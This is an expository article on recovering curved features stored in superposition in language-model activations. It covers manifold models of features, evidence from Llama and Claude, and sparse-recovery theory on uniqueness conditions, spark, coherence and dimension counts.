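# Recovery limits for curved features stored in superposition

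## Superposed and curved features, and what recovering one means

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Feature recovery means working out from the network's activations which features it has represented and with what values. An activation is the vector of d numbers that a layer produces for one input. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, d is 4,096. Feature recovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained networks by examining their inner workings.

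Many of the d numbers, or neurons, respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of them must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to small "toy" networks that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. Most of the theory since then has treated a feature as a single direction in activation space. But some features of language models look more like circles, helices or curved sheets, and a theory of recovery has to specify whether and how its guarantees apply to them.

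### Directions in superposition

In the direction model, better known as the linear representation hypothesis, every feature i has a fixed vector wᵢ, and an activation x is a weighted sum of these vectors:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_G w_G

Here G is the number of features and fᵢ is the value of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent. The model also assumes sparsity, meaning that at most k values are nonzero on any one input, where k is much smaller than d.

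A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Once G exceeds d, some directions overlap, which causes interference. If every wᵢ has length one, reading feature j by taking the inner product of x with wⱼ gives fⱼ plus an unwanted term for every other active feature i, equal to fᵢ times the inner product of wᵢ and wⱼ.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that stores red, green and blue in a plane, along three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. These vectors sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours does not change the point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) therefore lands on the same point as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). If each colour may use at most two of the three vectors, and no amount may be negative, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one colour.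 Both rules are necessary, because the first excludes the salmon pink, and without the second the dark red would share its point with minus one third of green plus minus one third of blue. The rules also mean that colours needing all three vectors, such as white and salmon, can no longer be stored.

### From directions to manifolds

A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the direction model by giving each feature i a manifold Mᵢ in place of a vector. An activation is then a sum of one point from each active manifold:

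x = Σ mᵢ over the active features i, with each mᵢ on Mᵢ

Bhalla and colleagues call this an additive mixture of manifolds. The direction model is the special case in which every Mᵢ is a ray, the set of all non-negative multiples of wᵢ. Choosing a point on the ray is then the same as choosing the value fᵢ, and the sum becomes the earlier one. They use the wider model as a setting in which they can prove results, and do not claim that real networks follow it. They also admit that they use the word "manifold" partly in the hope that the data will turn out to fit it.

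A curved feature has an intrinsic dimension r, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and a span dimension b, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. For a ray, both are 1. For a circle, r is 1 because a single angle locates a point, but b is 2 because the smallest flat space that contains the circle is a plane.

| Shape | A point on it | r | b |
|---|---|---|---|
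| Ray | f · w | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | (cos θ, sin θ) | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | (cos θ, sin θ, aθ) | 1 | 3 |
| Sphere | a point at distance 1 from the centre | 2 | 3 |
| Clifford torus | (cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ) | 2 | 4 |

The Clifford torus is the surface traced by two independent angles, each running around its own circle, with the circles in perpendicular planes. The surface of a doughnut has the same topology and needs only three dimensions, but unlike the Clifford torus, it stretches one circle more than the other.

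A layer can hold fewer features without overlap when their span dimensions are larger. Bhalla and colleagues say that superposition arises when the features' span dimensions add up to more than d. For G rays, which each have span dimension 1, this is the familiar condition G > d. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold 4,096 rays without overlap, but only 2,048 circles or 1,024 Clifford tori.

What counts as part of a feature is partly a matter of convention. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) includes a feature's strength, so the whole curve can shrink towards the origin. A circle then becomes a filled disc, and its intrinsic dimension rises from one to two while its span dimension stays at two.

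The direction model can also describe a circle. With two perpendicular vectors u and v, every point on the circle is cos θ times u plus sin θ times v, a sum of two directions with signed values. This description omits the fact that the two values both depend on θ and are never zero at the same time. The models therefore differ less in which vectors can occur than in what counts as one feature and which combinations of values a decoder may rule out in advance.

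### Evidence from trained networks

Bhalla and colleagues looked for curved features in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They fed the model sentences that differ mainly in one concept and plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. In their catalogue, the activations for 420 sentences about days of the week form a circle, those for 199 dates form a helix ordered by year, and those for about 900 colour codes form a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it.

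Not every feature was curved. The same catalogue lists temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, though such a line may still bend. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that, in a later layer of the same model, ages lie on an open curve that bends enough to make straight-line distances misleading.

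A shape in a plot could be a by-product that the network never uses. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing an activation partway through the computation and watching the output. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the activations for successive values of a concept, then moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "red", "orange" and "yellow" changed smoothly.

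Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight paths between activations in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's output probability shifted through the days in calendar order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. They also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output distributions. For ages, distance along the fitted curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the corresponding curve of outputs, compared with only 0.36 for straight-line distance. The difference was smaller for weekdays, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.89.

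The most detailed case comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens (chunks of text) but no layout, so it has to keep a running count of characters. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve with r = 1, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance.

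Removing those dimensions hurt the model's predictions badly only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than a smooth plot, because the intervention changes one specific quantity and the model's behaviour changes with it.

Gurnee and colleagues also explain why a network would represent the count as a curve. Fitting 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would require some very long vectors, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. A rippling curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct with vectors of similar length. A linear map can also rotate this curve, which it cannot do to a one-dimensional code. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between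 positions in the text, rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for line width, and so detect that the margin is near.

A linear probe, which is an ordinary regression from activation to count, reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.985 on this curved feature. A high R² from a linear probe in other studies therefore does not show that the feature is a direction.

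*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later used the same task to compare forms of supervision for the character count. Training towards an idealised helix left a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, slightly below the 7.9 from training on the bare number but above the 4.6 from training on the task itself, so the task evidently required more than the curve.

Some curved features exist, but it is less clear how common they are. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) examined layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 with a method that allows multi-dimensional units, and found that multi-dimensional geometry was widespread, although the dominant concepts were often close to linear. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested predictions of the direction model on two text-embedding models. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild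 each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, at sizes from 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70 per cent of the features found at size 4,096 had a match at every larger size. So much agreement would be surprising if the directions were arbitrary cuts through curved objects. The direction model probably describes a good part of what these networks store, with curved features alongside.

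### The dispute over circles

The weekday circle is the standard example of a curved feature, and now the most contested. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether anything lies on the arcs between the seven days. They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the fitted ring at constant speed, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Steering along the same kind of path in layers close to the output gave a smoother response, which would explain Wurgaft and colleagues' result.

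They also found no intermediate values between weekdays. Clock time did not fill the gaps, for example by placing Monday evening towards Tuesday, because 99.8 per cent of the variation due to clock time lay outside the weekday plane. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along an off-ring direction shifted it by one to two hours. When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved inwards along the spoke for one of them, rather than along the arc between them.

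Gupta and colleagues limit the claim to weekdays. A concept with seven discrete values is the kind most likely to look discrete, and they leave colour, which varies continuously, to future work. They also caution that low sensitivity to steering in a region is an imperfect sign that activations naturally occur there. Their experiments do not test the counting curve, which has 150 closely spaced values and is supported by direct interventions.

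If they are right about weekdays, the feature is a set of seven rays in a plane. Its span dimension is still two, so any result that uses only the plane still holds. Strength is its only continuous coordinate, and the angle takes one of seven values. One could equally call it seven directions stored in two dimensions with one active at a time, which is the direction model in superposition.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism by which separate directions could arrange themselves in calendar order, and demonstrate it for the names of the months. They trained an autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. Every feature is one-dimensional by construction, because a word is either present or absent. The vectors the autoencoder learned for the twelve months nevertheless formed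 a circle.

Correlations between the months cause the ring. January appears more often with December and February than with August. When features occur together, overlap between their directions can help reconstruction, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. In this network, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". An autoencoder with fewer dimensions than features uses such correlations, and cyclic correlations produce a ring. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features, the ring appeared with fewer than six hidden dimensions, gave way to pairs of opposite directions as dimensions were added, and disappeared when there were enough dimensions for all twelve.

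Prieto and colleagues do not conclude that every circle is of this kind. They distinguish presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there, from value-coding features, which encode a number such as an angle or a coordinate. A network trained to add numbers on a clock face develops circles although its inputs are uncorrelated. The network uses these circles to compute its answers, since keeping only the value-coding dimensions preserved 94 per cent accuracy and deleting them cut accuracy to 3 per cent.

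The months experiment shows that correlated directions can produce a ring in a shallow autoencoder, but not that they produced the rings in Llama. Still, it means that a circular plot is not enough to infer a continuous circular feature. Whether activations alone could distinguish such a feature from a set of correlated directions is a question about learning.

### Four questions about recovery

In the weakest sense, recovering a feature means finding the support, the set of features active on an input. A stronger sense requires finding each contribution mᵢ, the exact vector that feature i added to the sum. For a curved feature, one may also want the coordinate, such as the angle on a circle or the character count. Whether any of these can be recovered depends on the answers to four separate questions.

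Even with a noiseless activation and a complete list of the manifolds, two different admissible choices of points may add up to the same vector. This is called a collision, and the dark red and the salmon pink are an example. No decoder can tell which choice produced the activation, however much computing power it has, because both give the same vector. One can require that no collisions exist, or only that they have probability zero.

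Real activations contain noise and leftovers that the model of features does not describe, so uniqueness alone is not enough. Take two unit directions one degree apart. Their values are unique in principle, but replacing one unit of the first with one unit of the second moves the activation by less than 0.02, and a disturbance of that size hides which feature was active. Peng and colleagues state the required margin for the direction model. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the wᵢ. They ask for a number γ > 0 such that

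‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries

The 2k appears because v is the difference between two lists of values, each with k non-zero entries. If two activations lie within ε of each other, their lists of values lie within ε/γ of each other, so the guarantee is weak when γ is small.

Even when a stable answer exists, a given decoder may fail to find it. For example, suppose two features lie on a single line, point in opposite directions and are rarely active together. The sign of the activation is then almost always enough to tell which one is present. Yet Shi and colleagues show that every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a decoder with a simple threshold approaches perfect recovery as the features become sparser. Exhaustive search is the most powerful decoder, but it is usually impossible to run. With 10,000 features and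 10 active, there are about 10³³ supports to try.

All of this assumes that the features are known, but in a trained network an investigator has to infer the manifolds from a collection of activations. More than one set of manifolds may fit those activations. Suppose two circles in perpendicular planes are active on exactly the same inputs, with independent angles. Their sums trace out a Clifford torus, and the activations are identical whether the network has two features, each with r = 1 and b = 2, or a single feature with r = 2 and b = 4.

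## Unique decomposition when features occupy known subspaces

A feature is flat if it can take any value in a b-dimensional subspace. When all of a layer's features are flat and already known, sparse recovery theory from signal processing gives an exact condition for avoiding collisions.

A curved feature occupies only part of its span, as a circle occupies only part of its plane. If activations decompose uniquely when each feature can take any value in its span, they also decompose uniquely when each feature is restricted to its curve. The converse does not hold, because every collision between two planes may involve points off the circles.

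### Activations as block-sparse codes

For each feature i, choose b linearly independent vectors that span its subspace and write them as the columns of a matrix Dᵢ. These b columns form a block. Placing the G blocks side by side gives the dictionary D, which has d rows and Gb columns, and an activation becomes

x = Dz = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

Each block zᵢ is a list of b numbers that locates the contribution of feature i within its subspace, and it is zero when the feature is absent. The full list z, made up of G blocks, is the code of the activation. A code is admissible if at most k of its blocks are nonzero. Choosing different spanning vectors changes only the numbers inside each block, not which blocks are nonzero (Eldar and Mishali, 2008, *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*).

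Once the k active blocks are fixed, x lies in a linear subspace of at most kb dimensions. Each possible support gives one such subspace, and the set of admissible activations is the union of these subspaces. The union is not a subspace, because the sum of two admissible activations can have 2k active blocks.

Mishali and Eldar (2011), in *Sub-Nyquist Sampling*, credit this model to Yue Lu and Minh Do, who developed it for measuring signals. In *Sampling Signals from a Union of Subspaces* (Lu and Do, 2008), a device takes a few linear measurements of a signal that lies in one of many known subspaces, and the problem is to identify the signal from those measurements. In a network layer, the code corresponds to the signal and D to the device, since D compresses Gb numbers into d.

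### The collision condition

Suppose two admissible codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. A block of z − z′ can be nonzero only where z or z′ has a nonzero block, so z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero blocks.

The converse also holds. Suppose D maps some nonzero code v with at most 2k active blocks to zero. We can split those blocks into two groups of at most k, and let z contain the first group and z′ the second with its signs reversed. Then z − z′ = v, so z and z′ are different admissible codes with the same activation. Collisions therefore exist exactly when D maps a nonzero code with at most 2k active blocks to zero.

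Eldar and Mishali state the condition in this form. Lu and Do had given a more general version for any list of permitted subspaces, which requires the linear map to be one-to-one on the sum of every two subspaces in the list. They picture the simplest case as three lines in space projected onto a plane. A point on the plane identifies the original line unless two lines have the same projection.

In terms of the dictionary, the columns of any 2k blocks must be linearly independent. That makes 2kb independent columns in a space of d dimensions, so uniform uniqueness, the complete absence of collisions, requires

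d ≥ 2kb whenever G ≥ 2k

If the layer has fewer than 2k features, all Gb columns must be independent, which rules out superposition altogether.

The three colour vectors in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' example, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), show how the condition can fail. Here d = 2 and b = 1. Codes with one active feature never collide, because no two of the vectors lie on the same line. Collisions become possible when two features can be active, because the three vectors sum to zero and so w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) therefore both give the point (1/2, √3/2), and D maps their difference, (1, 1, 1), to zero. Every pair of these vectors is linearly independent, so comparing features two at a time would not reveal the problem.

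Banning negative amounts, as before, removes these collisions. Any two different codes for the same point differ by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so if both are non-negative, the larger one must have three active colours. The requirement d ≥ 2kb applies to features that fill their subspaces with both positive and negative values, and a layer whose features take only non-negative values may avoid some of the collisions covered by the theorem.

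The factor of two arises because the support is unknown. If we knew which k blocks were active, we would need only kb independent columns, and hence kb dimensions. Mishali and Eldar describe the same doubling for radio signals. A signal made of N frequency bands, each of width B, needs NB samples per second if the positions of the bands are known, and 2NB if they are not.

Counting the free numbers in a signal can therefore underestimate the dimensions it needs. Lu and Do give the example of piecewise polynomials. A function made of two straight segments with a break between them has five free numbers, two for each segment and one for the position of the break. But identifying every such function takes a minimum of six linear measurements, because the difference between two such functions can have three segments, which take six numbers to describe once the breaks are fixed.

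### Collisions with probability zero

Two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space meet in a line. Suppose each plane is a feature with b = 2, and only one feature is active at a time (k = 1). Then 2kb = 4 exceeds d = 3, and uniform uniqueness fails because a point on the shared line could have come from either plane. But a point drawn at random from one of the planes misses the line with probability one, so its decomposition is almost surely unique.

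Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Sampling Theorems for Signals from the Union of Finite-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove general results of both kinds. For features that fill b-dimensional subspaces, their theorems give two thresholds:

- If d ≥ 2kb, almost every dictionary is free of collisions.
- If d > kb, almost every dictionary gives unique codes to almost every activation.

"Almost every dictionary" means that a dictionary with randomly drawn columns has the property with probability one. Lu and Do had shown only that suitable linear maps are dense, meaning that one exists arbitrarily close to any given map. A dense set can still have probability zero, as the rational numbers do on a line.

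A dimension count explains the second threshold. Let S and T be the subspaces of activations produced by two different supports of k blocks each. For a generic dictionary with d > kb, both have dimension kb. If S and T together span the layer, they intersect in a subspace of dimension 2kb − d, which is less than kb. Otherwise, they intersect only in the span of their common blocks, where activations decompose the same way under both supports. In either case, the ambiguous activations lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of S. There are finitely many supports T to compare with S, and a finite union of lower-dimensional subspaces has measure zero in S.

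The argument fails at d = kb because every support then spans the whole layer, so any support can produce any activation. This happens with the colour vectors when k = 2, where a typical point in the plane has three codes, one for each pair of vectors.

For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the first threshold allows up to 2,048 active rays or 1,024 active circles, counting each circle as a full plane. The second allows up to 4,095 rays or 2,047 circles. Neither threshold depends on G, the total number of features, so uniqueness in this idealised setting depends on how many features are active. The total matters once activations contain noise. Blumensath and Davies show that the dimension needed for a stable inverse must grow with the logarithm of the number of subspaces.

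Both results hold for almost every dictionary, but a trained dictionary could be one of the exceptions because training does not draw feature directions at random. In the word-count autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, correlations caused the directions for the twelve months to form a ring in a plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent.

The result for d > kb also assumes that a feature's values are spread through its subspace, with no probability concentrated on a lower-dimensional set such as a circle in a plane. Extending this result to curved features therefore requires a separate argument, whereas the guarantee for d ≥ 2kb applies to them directly.

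### Spark

When every feature is a single direction (b = 1), the collision condition is usually stated in terms of the dictionary's spark, a term Donoho and Elad introduced in 2003. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) state in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that a code with fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries is the unique sparsest code for its activation. The three colour vectors have spark 3, so this theorem covers one active colour but not two.

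The proof again uses the difference between two codes for the same activation, which must have at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. If one code is sparse, any other must therefore be much denser. In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1, and a dictionary with random Gaussian entries has this maximum spark with probability one. With such a dictionary in 4,096 dimensions, if an activation has an exact code with 50 active atoms, any other exact code for it needs at least 4,047.

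Confirming a large spark takes an enormous amount of computation. The rank of a matrix is easy to compute, but Bruckstein and colleagues note that finding the spark requires a search over subsets of columns. To confirm that no two codes with 64 active atoms produce the same vector in a dictionary of 32,768 atoms, a direct search would have to test every set of 128 atoms for linear dependence, and there are about 10³⁶² such sets.

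Showing that the spark is small can be much easier, because one small dependent set is enough. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekday features are seven rays in a plane, any three of them are linearly dependent. A dictionary with a separate atom for each day would then have a spark of at most 3, however well separated its other 32,761 atoms were, and the spark theorem would guarantee uniqueness only for activations with one active atom. In a trained network the seven directions will not lie exactly in a plane, so the spark may be larger, but noise would still make codes that use several weekdays at once almost impossible to tell apart.

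### How grouping atoms removes collisions

One remedy is to treat the weekday plane as a single block with b = 2. The block then contributes one vector in the plane, so there is no need to work out which three days add up to that vector.

Another option is to keep the seven atoms and rule out any support that contains two weekdays. The difference of two permitted codes then contains at most two weekday atoms, which are independent as long as no two days lie on the same line. Lu and Do's condition covers this case because it applies to any list of permitted supports. But the rule assumes that the network never represents two weekdays in one activation, and an investigator would need evidence for that.

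Eldar and Mishali construct a small dictionary that shows how much blocks can help. It has four dimensions and six columns, which form three blocks of two. Before scaling to unit length, the columns are:

| Block | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | (1, 3, 1, 1) |

Suppose first that any two columns may be active. The vector (1, 2, 1, 1) then has two codes: the second column of block 3 plus the first column of block 2, and the second column of block 1 plus twice the second column of block 2. The spark is 4, so the theorem for single atoms applies only to codes with one active column.

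Now suppose that only one block may be active at a time. Two columns can still be active, but only if they are in the same block. Both codes for (1, 2, 1, 1) mix columns from different blocks, so neither is allowed any longer. The four columns of any two blocks are linearly independent, so every vector in the model has exactly one code. Uniqueness holds here with d = 4, the smallest value that satisfies d ≥ 2kb for k = 1 and b = 2.

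The blocks help by reducing the number of possible supports. There are fifteen ways to choose two columns out of six, but only three ways to choose a block. For a curved feature, this reduction requires no extra assumption if the investigator has identified the feature's span correctly, because the coordinates of a circle are active together by construction.

### Coherence as a certificate

Because the spark is hard to compute, researchers use simpler quantities that bound it. The usual one is the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. For 32,768 atoms this means comparing about 537 million pairs, which is routine.

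A short argument connects coherence to spark. Suppose p unit atoms are dependent, so that

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_p a_p = 0

with no vᵢ equal to zero, and number the atoms so that v₁ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Take the inner product of both sides with a₁. The first term becomes v₁, and the other p − 1 terms must cancel it. Each of them is at most μ|v₁| in size, so (p − 1)μ ≥ 1. Any dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, and the spark is at least that large. Combined with the spark theorem, this gives the guarantee that Bruckstein and colleagues state: codes are unique if

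k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The coherence can be computed, and if it is small enough, the code is unique. Two practical algorithms also find the code under the same condition.

Unfortunately, μ cannot be very small when atoms greatly outnumber dimensions. Consider c unit atoms in d dimensions, and add up the squared inner products of all ordered pairs, including each atom with itself. The total is at least c²/d, with equality when the atoms spread their weight evenly over all d dimensions. The pairs of an atom with itself account for c of it. The remaining c(c − 1) pairs share at least c²/d − c, and the largest squared inner product cannot be below their average. Hence

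μ² ≥ (c − d) / (d(c − 1))

This is known as the Welch bound. For 32,768 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, it gives μ ≥ 0.0146. Then ½(1 + 1/μ) is at most 34.7, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 34 active atoms for any dictionary of this size.

The certificate therefore does not cover a sparse autoencoder of this size that uses 64 atoms per activation. Certifying 64 active atoms requires coherence below 1/127, and by the Welch bound, fewer than 5,500 atoms can have coherence that low in 4,096 dimensions. For 256 active atoms the limit is 4,161 atoms, only 65 more than the number of dimensions, so coherence can certify codes with many active atoms only when there is hardly any superposition.

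The figure of 34 is also a best case. Bruckstein and colleagues report that the coherence of random dictionaries typically scales as the square root of log(cd)/d, which is larger than the Welch bound. For 32,768 random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.09, so the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness for codes with up to roughly five active atoms. Yet a random dictionary almost surely has the maximum spark of 4,097, which makes codes with up to 2,048 active atoms unique. The lack of a coherence guarantee is therefore no evidence of a collision, which can only be proved by finding a linearly dependent set of at most 2k atoms.

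The certificate is this conservative because it uses the largest overlap as the bound for every overlap. Cumulative coherence is a finer measure that instead sums an atom's largest overlaps with a set of other atoms. Suppose each atom has an inner product of 0.5 with one neighbour and at most 0.02 with every other atom. The ordinary coherence is 0.5, which certifies only a single active atom. But in the argument above, the other p − 1 terms sum to at most 0.5 + 0.02(p − 2) times |v₁|. That factor is below 1 for any set of up to 26 atoms, so codes with up to 13 active atoms are unique.

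### Block coherence

For features with b > 1, the coherence of individual atoms can be misleading. Suppose two atoms 10 degrees apart span the plane of a circle. Their inner product is 0.98, so the certificate for single atoms covers only one active atom in the entire dictionary. But two perpendicular atoms would span the same plane, so the overlap between the first two doesn't affect whether circles can be told apart.

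Block coherence measures the overlap between subspaces instead. With the columns of each block chosen to be perpendicular unit vectors, the block coherence μ_B is the largest inner product between a unit vector in one feature's subspace and a unit vector in another's. This is the cosine of the smallest angle between any two of the subspaces. In *Block-Sparsity*, Eldar and Bölcskei (2008) introduced a measure that differs from μ_B by a factor of b, and proved that two recovery methods succeed when their measure is small enough. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2011) extends ordinary and cumulative coherence to subspaces.

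The earlier argument also works with blocks in place of atoms. If p blocks are dependent, one of them has the coefficient vector with the largest norm. The other p − 1 must cancel its contribution, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ_B of it. Codes are therefore unique if k < ½(1 + 1/μ_B), where k now counts active features.

The averaging argument behind the Welch bound also applies to blocks and gives μ_B² ≥ (Gb − d) / (d(G − 1)). The next table applies all these results to a dictionary of 32,768 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, grouped into blocks of different sizes. The two middle columns assume a generic dictionary, and the last column assumes the smallest coherence that the bound allows.

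| b | Features G | Largest k with no collisions | Largest k with collisions of probability zero | Largest k that coherence could certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 4,095 | 34 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 24 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 512 | 1,023 | 17 |

With larger blocks, the certificate covers fewer features but more active atoms (34, then 48, then 68). It also remains far below the generic limit. If 100 circles were active in such a layer, block coherence could not be used to prove the decomposition unique, although it would be unique for almost every dictionary of that size.

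## How curvature changes the dimension count

The flat-subspace conditions count two dimensions for every active circle, although a circle of known radius has only one free coordinate. Let s be the total intrinsic dimension of the active features, so s = kr when k features are active and each has intrinsic dimension r. For features of fixed size, the condition for collisions to have probability zero weakens from d > kb to d > s. A layer with k active circles then needs k + 1 dimensions instead of 2k + 1.

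### Two circles in two, three and four dimensions

Suppose two circular features with known radii 2 and 1 are both active. The activation is x = u + w, where u lies on the larger circle and w on the smaller. Here s = 2, while the span dimensions add up to 4.

If both circles lie in the same plane, the sum behaves like a robot arm with two rigid links of lengths 2 and 1. The arm can reach a typical point with its elbow on either side of the line from shoulder to hand. For example, (2, 1) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 1), but also of (1.2, 1.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The two solutions are mirror images across the line through the origin and x. They coincide only when the arm is fully stretched or folded back on itself, so both angles are ambiguous for almost every activation. If the radii were equal, the reflection would only swap u and w.

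In three dimensions, let the larger circle lie in the plane of the first and second axes, and the smaller in the plane of the first and third. With angles θ and φ, the activation is

x = (2 cos θ + cos φ, 2 sin θ, sin φ)

The second coordinate gives sin θ, which determines cos θ up to sign, and the third does the same for φ. This leaves at most four sign combinations, and the first coordinate normally fits only one. It fits two when 2 cos θ and cos φ are nonzero and sum to zero. For instance, (1, √3, 0) + (−1, 0, 0) and (−1, √3, 0) + (1, 0, 0) both give (0, √3, 0). The angle pairs where this happens form curves in the two-dimensional set of all pairs. These curves have zero area, so a pair drawn from a continuous joint distribution avoids them with probability one.

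The same argument applies to any two distinct planes through the origin of three-dimensional space, because they share a line. In a collision, u must move along that line, and w must move the same distance in the opposite direction. A circle has at most two chords with a given direction and length, so at most four collisions are possible for each distance.

No choice of planes in three dimensions removes all of these collisions. A linear map from the four coordinates of u and w to three dimensions must send some nonzero combined change of u and w to zero. That change, if scaled down enough, fits as a chord in each circle, or as a chord in one while the other point stays fixed. In four dimensions the planes can be independent, and linear algebra then recovers u and w from every activation.

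### Dimension as a covering count

Alberti, Bölcskei and colleagues (2018), in *Lossless Analog Compression*, prove a general version of the three-dimensional result. They measure the size of a set by how many small balls it takes to cover it. Let N(ρ) be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ that cover a bounded set. The set's Minkowski dimension is the limit, as ρ shrinks to zero, of

log N(ρ) / log(1/ρ)

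Halving ρ roughly doubles the number of balls needed to cover a circle and quadruples the number needed to cover a disc, so the circle has dimension 1 and the disc has dimension 2. The set of angle pairs for two circles also has dimension 2. If the limit that defines the dimension does not exist, the lower and upper limits give a lower and an upper Minkowski dimension.

For a dictionary of circles, the codes with one particular support of k features form a k-dimensional torus. The set of all admissible codes is a finite union of such tori, so its dimension is that of the largest torus. As with flat features, the dimension therefore does not depend on the total number of features G.

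Unbounded sets have infinite Minkowski dimension, so Alberti and colleagues use a modified version. To compute it, one divides the set into countably many bounded pieces and takes the largest dimension among them, choosing the division that makes this largest dimension as small as possible. The modified version also assigns dimension zero to the set of points 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which oddly has dimension 1/2 under the original definition. For the smooth manifolds considered here, the modified dimension equals the intrinsic dimension.

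The description complexity of a random vector is the smallest lower modified dimension of any set that contains the vector with probability one. A random point on the unit circle has description complexity 1, but it is not sparse in terms of subspaces. Each line through the origin meets the circle in only two points, so no finite collection of these lines can contain the point with probability one.

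The gap can be much wider. Two groups of ten random numbers give 100 products of one number from each group. The vector of these products needs a 100-dimensional subspace, but its description complexity is only 19. Twenty numbers determine the products, and one is redundant because doubling every number in one group and halving every number in the other leaves the products unchanged.

### When d exceeds s

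Alberti and colleagues show that if d exceeds the description complexity of the code, for almost every dictionary some decoder recovers the code from a noiseless activation with zero probability of error. For codes on smooth manifolds, the description complexity is at most s, so d > s is enough.

The proof fixes the true code z and bounds the probability that a rival z′ gives the same activation, which requires D(z′ − z) = 0. About ρ⁻ˢ balls of radius ρ cover the rivals. For a rival at some minimum distance from z, a randomly drawn dictionary sends the difference to within ρ of zero with probability of order ρᵈ, because all d coordinates must be small at once. The chance that any such rival collides with z is therefore at most of order ρᵈ⁻ˢ. This goes to zero with ρ when d > s, and the argument can be repeated for smaller and smaller minimum distances. So each fixed code is free of collisions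 for almost every dictionary. Averaging over codes then gives the theorem that a single dictionary works for almost every code.

The same result holds when two circles out of many are active in three dimensions. Each pair of circles produces a surface of possible activations, and the surfaces of two different pairs generally cross along curves, which have no area. If the features filled their planes instead, each pair would produce all of three-dimensional space, so any activation could come from any pair.

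*Almost Lossless Analog Signal Separation and Probabilistic Uncertainty Relations* (Stotz, Riegler and colleagues, 2015) studies the closely related problem of separating two added signals, x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂. A collision here means that a change in one signal exactly cancels a change in the other. The result holds when one matrix is any fixed matrix with independent columns, and only the other has to be generic. In the two-circle example, one circle's plane can be wherever training put it, and almost every plane works for the other, with the exceptions depending on the position of the first.

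The main theorem of Stotz and colleagues is asymptotic, unlike that of Alberti and colleagues. It guarantees an error probability as small as desired when the signals and the layer are large enough, but it does not guarantee zero error probability at a fixed width. Stotz and colleagues contrast their threshold with coherence guarantees, which require the number of dimensions to grow with the square of the number of active entries. Their threshold grows only in proportion to the dimension of the signals, but it permits failures on rare signals that a coherence guarantee would exclude.

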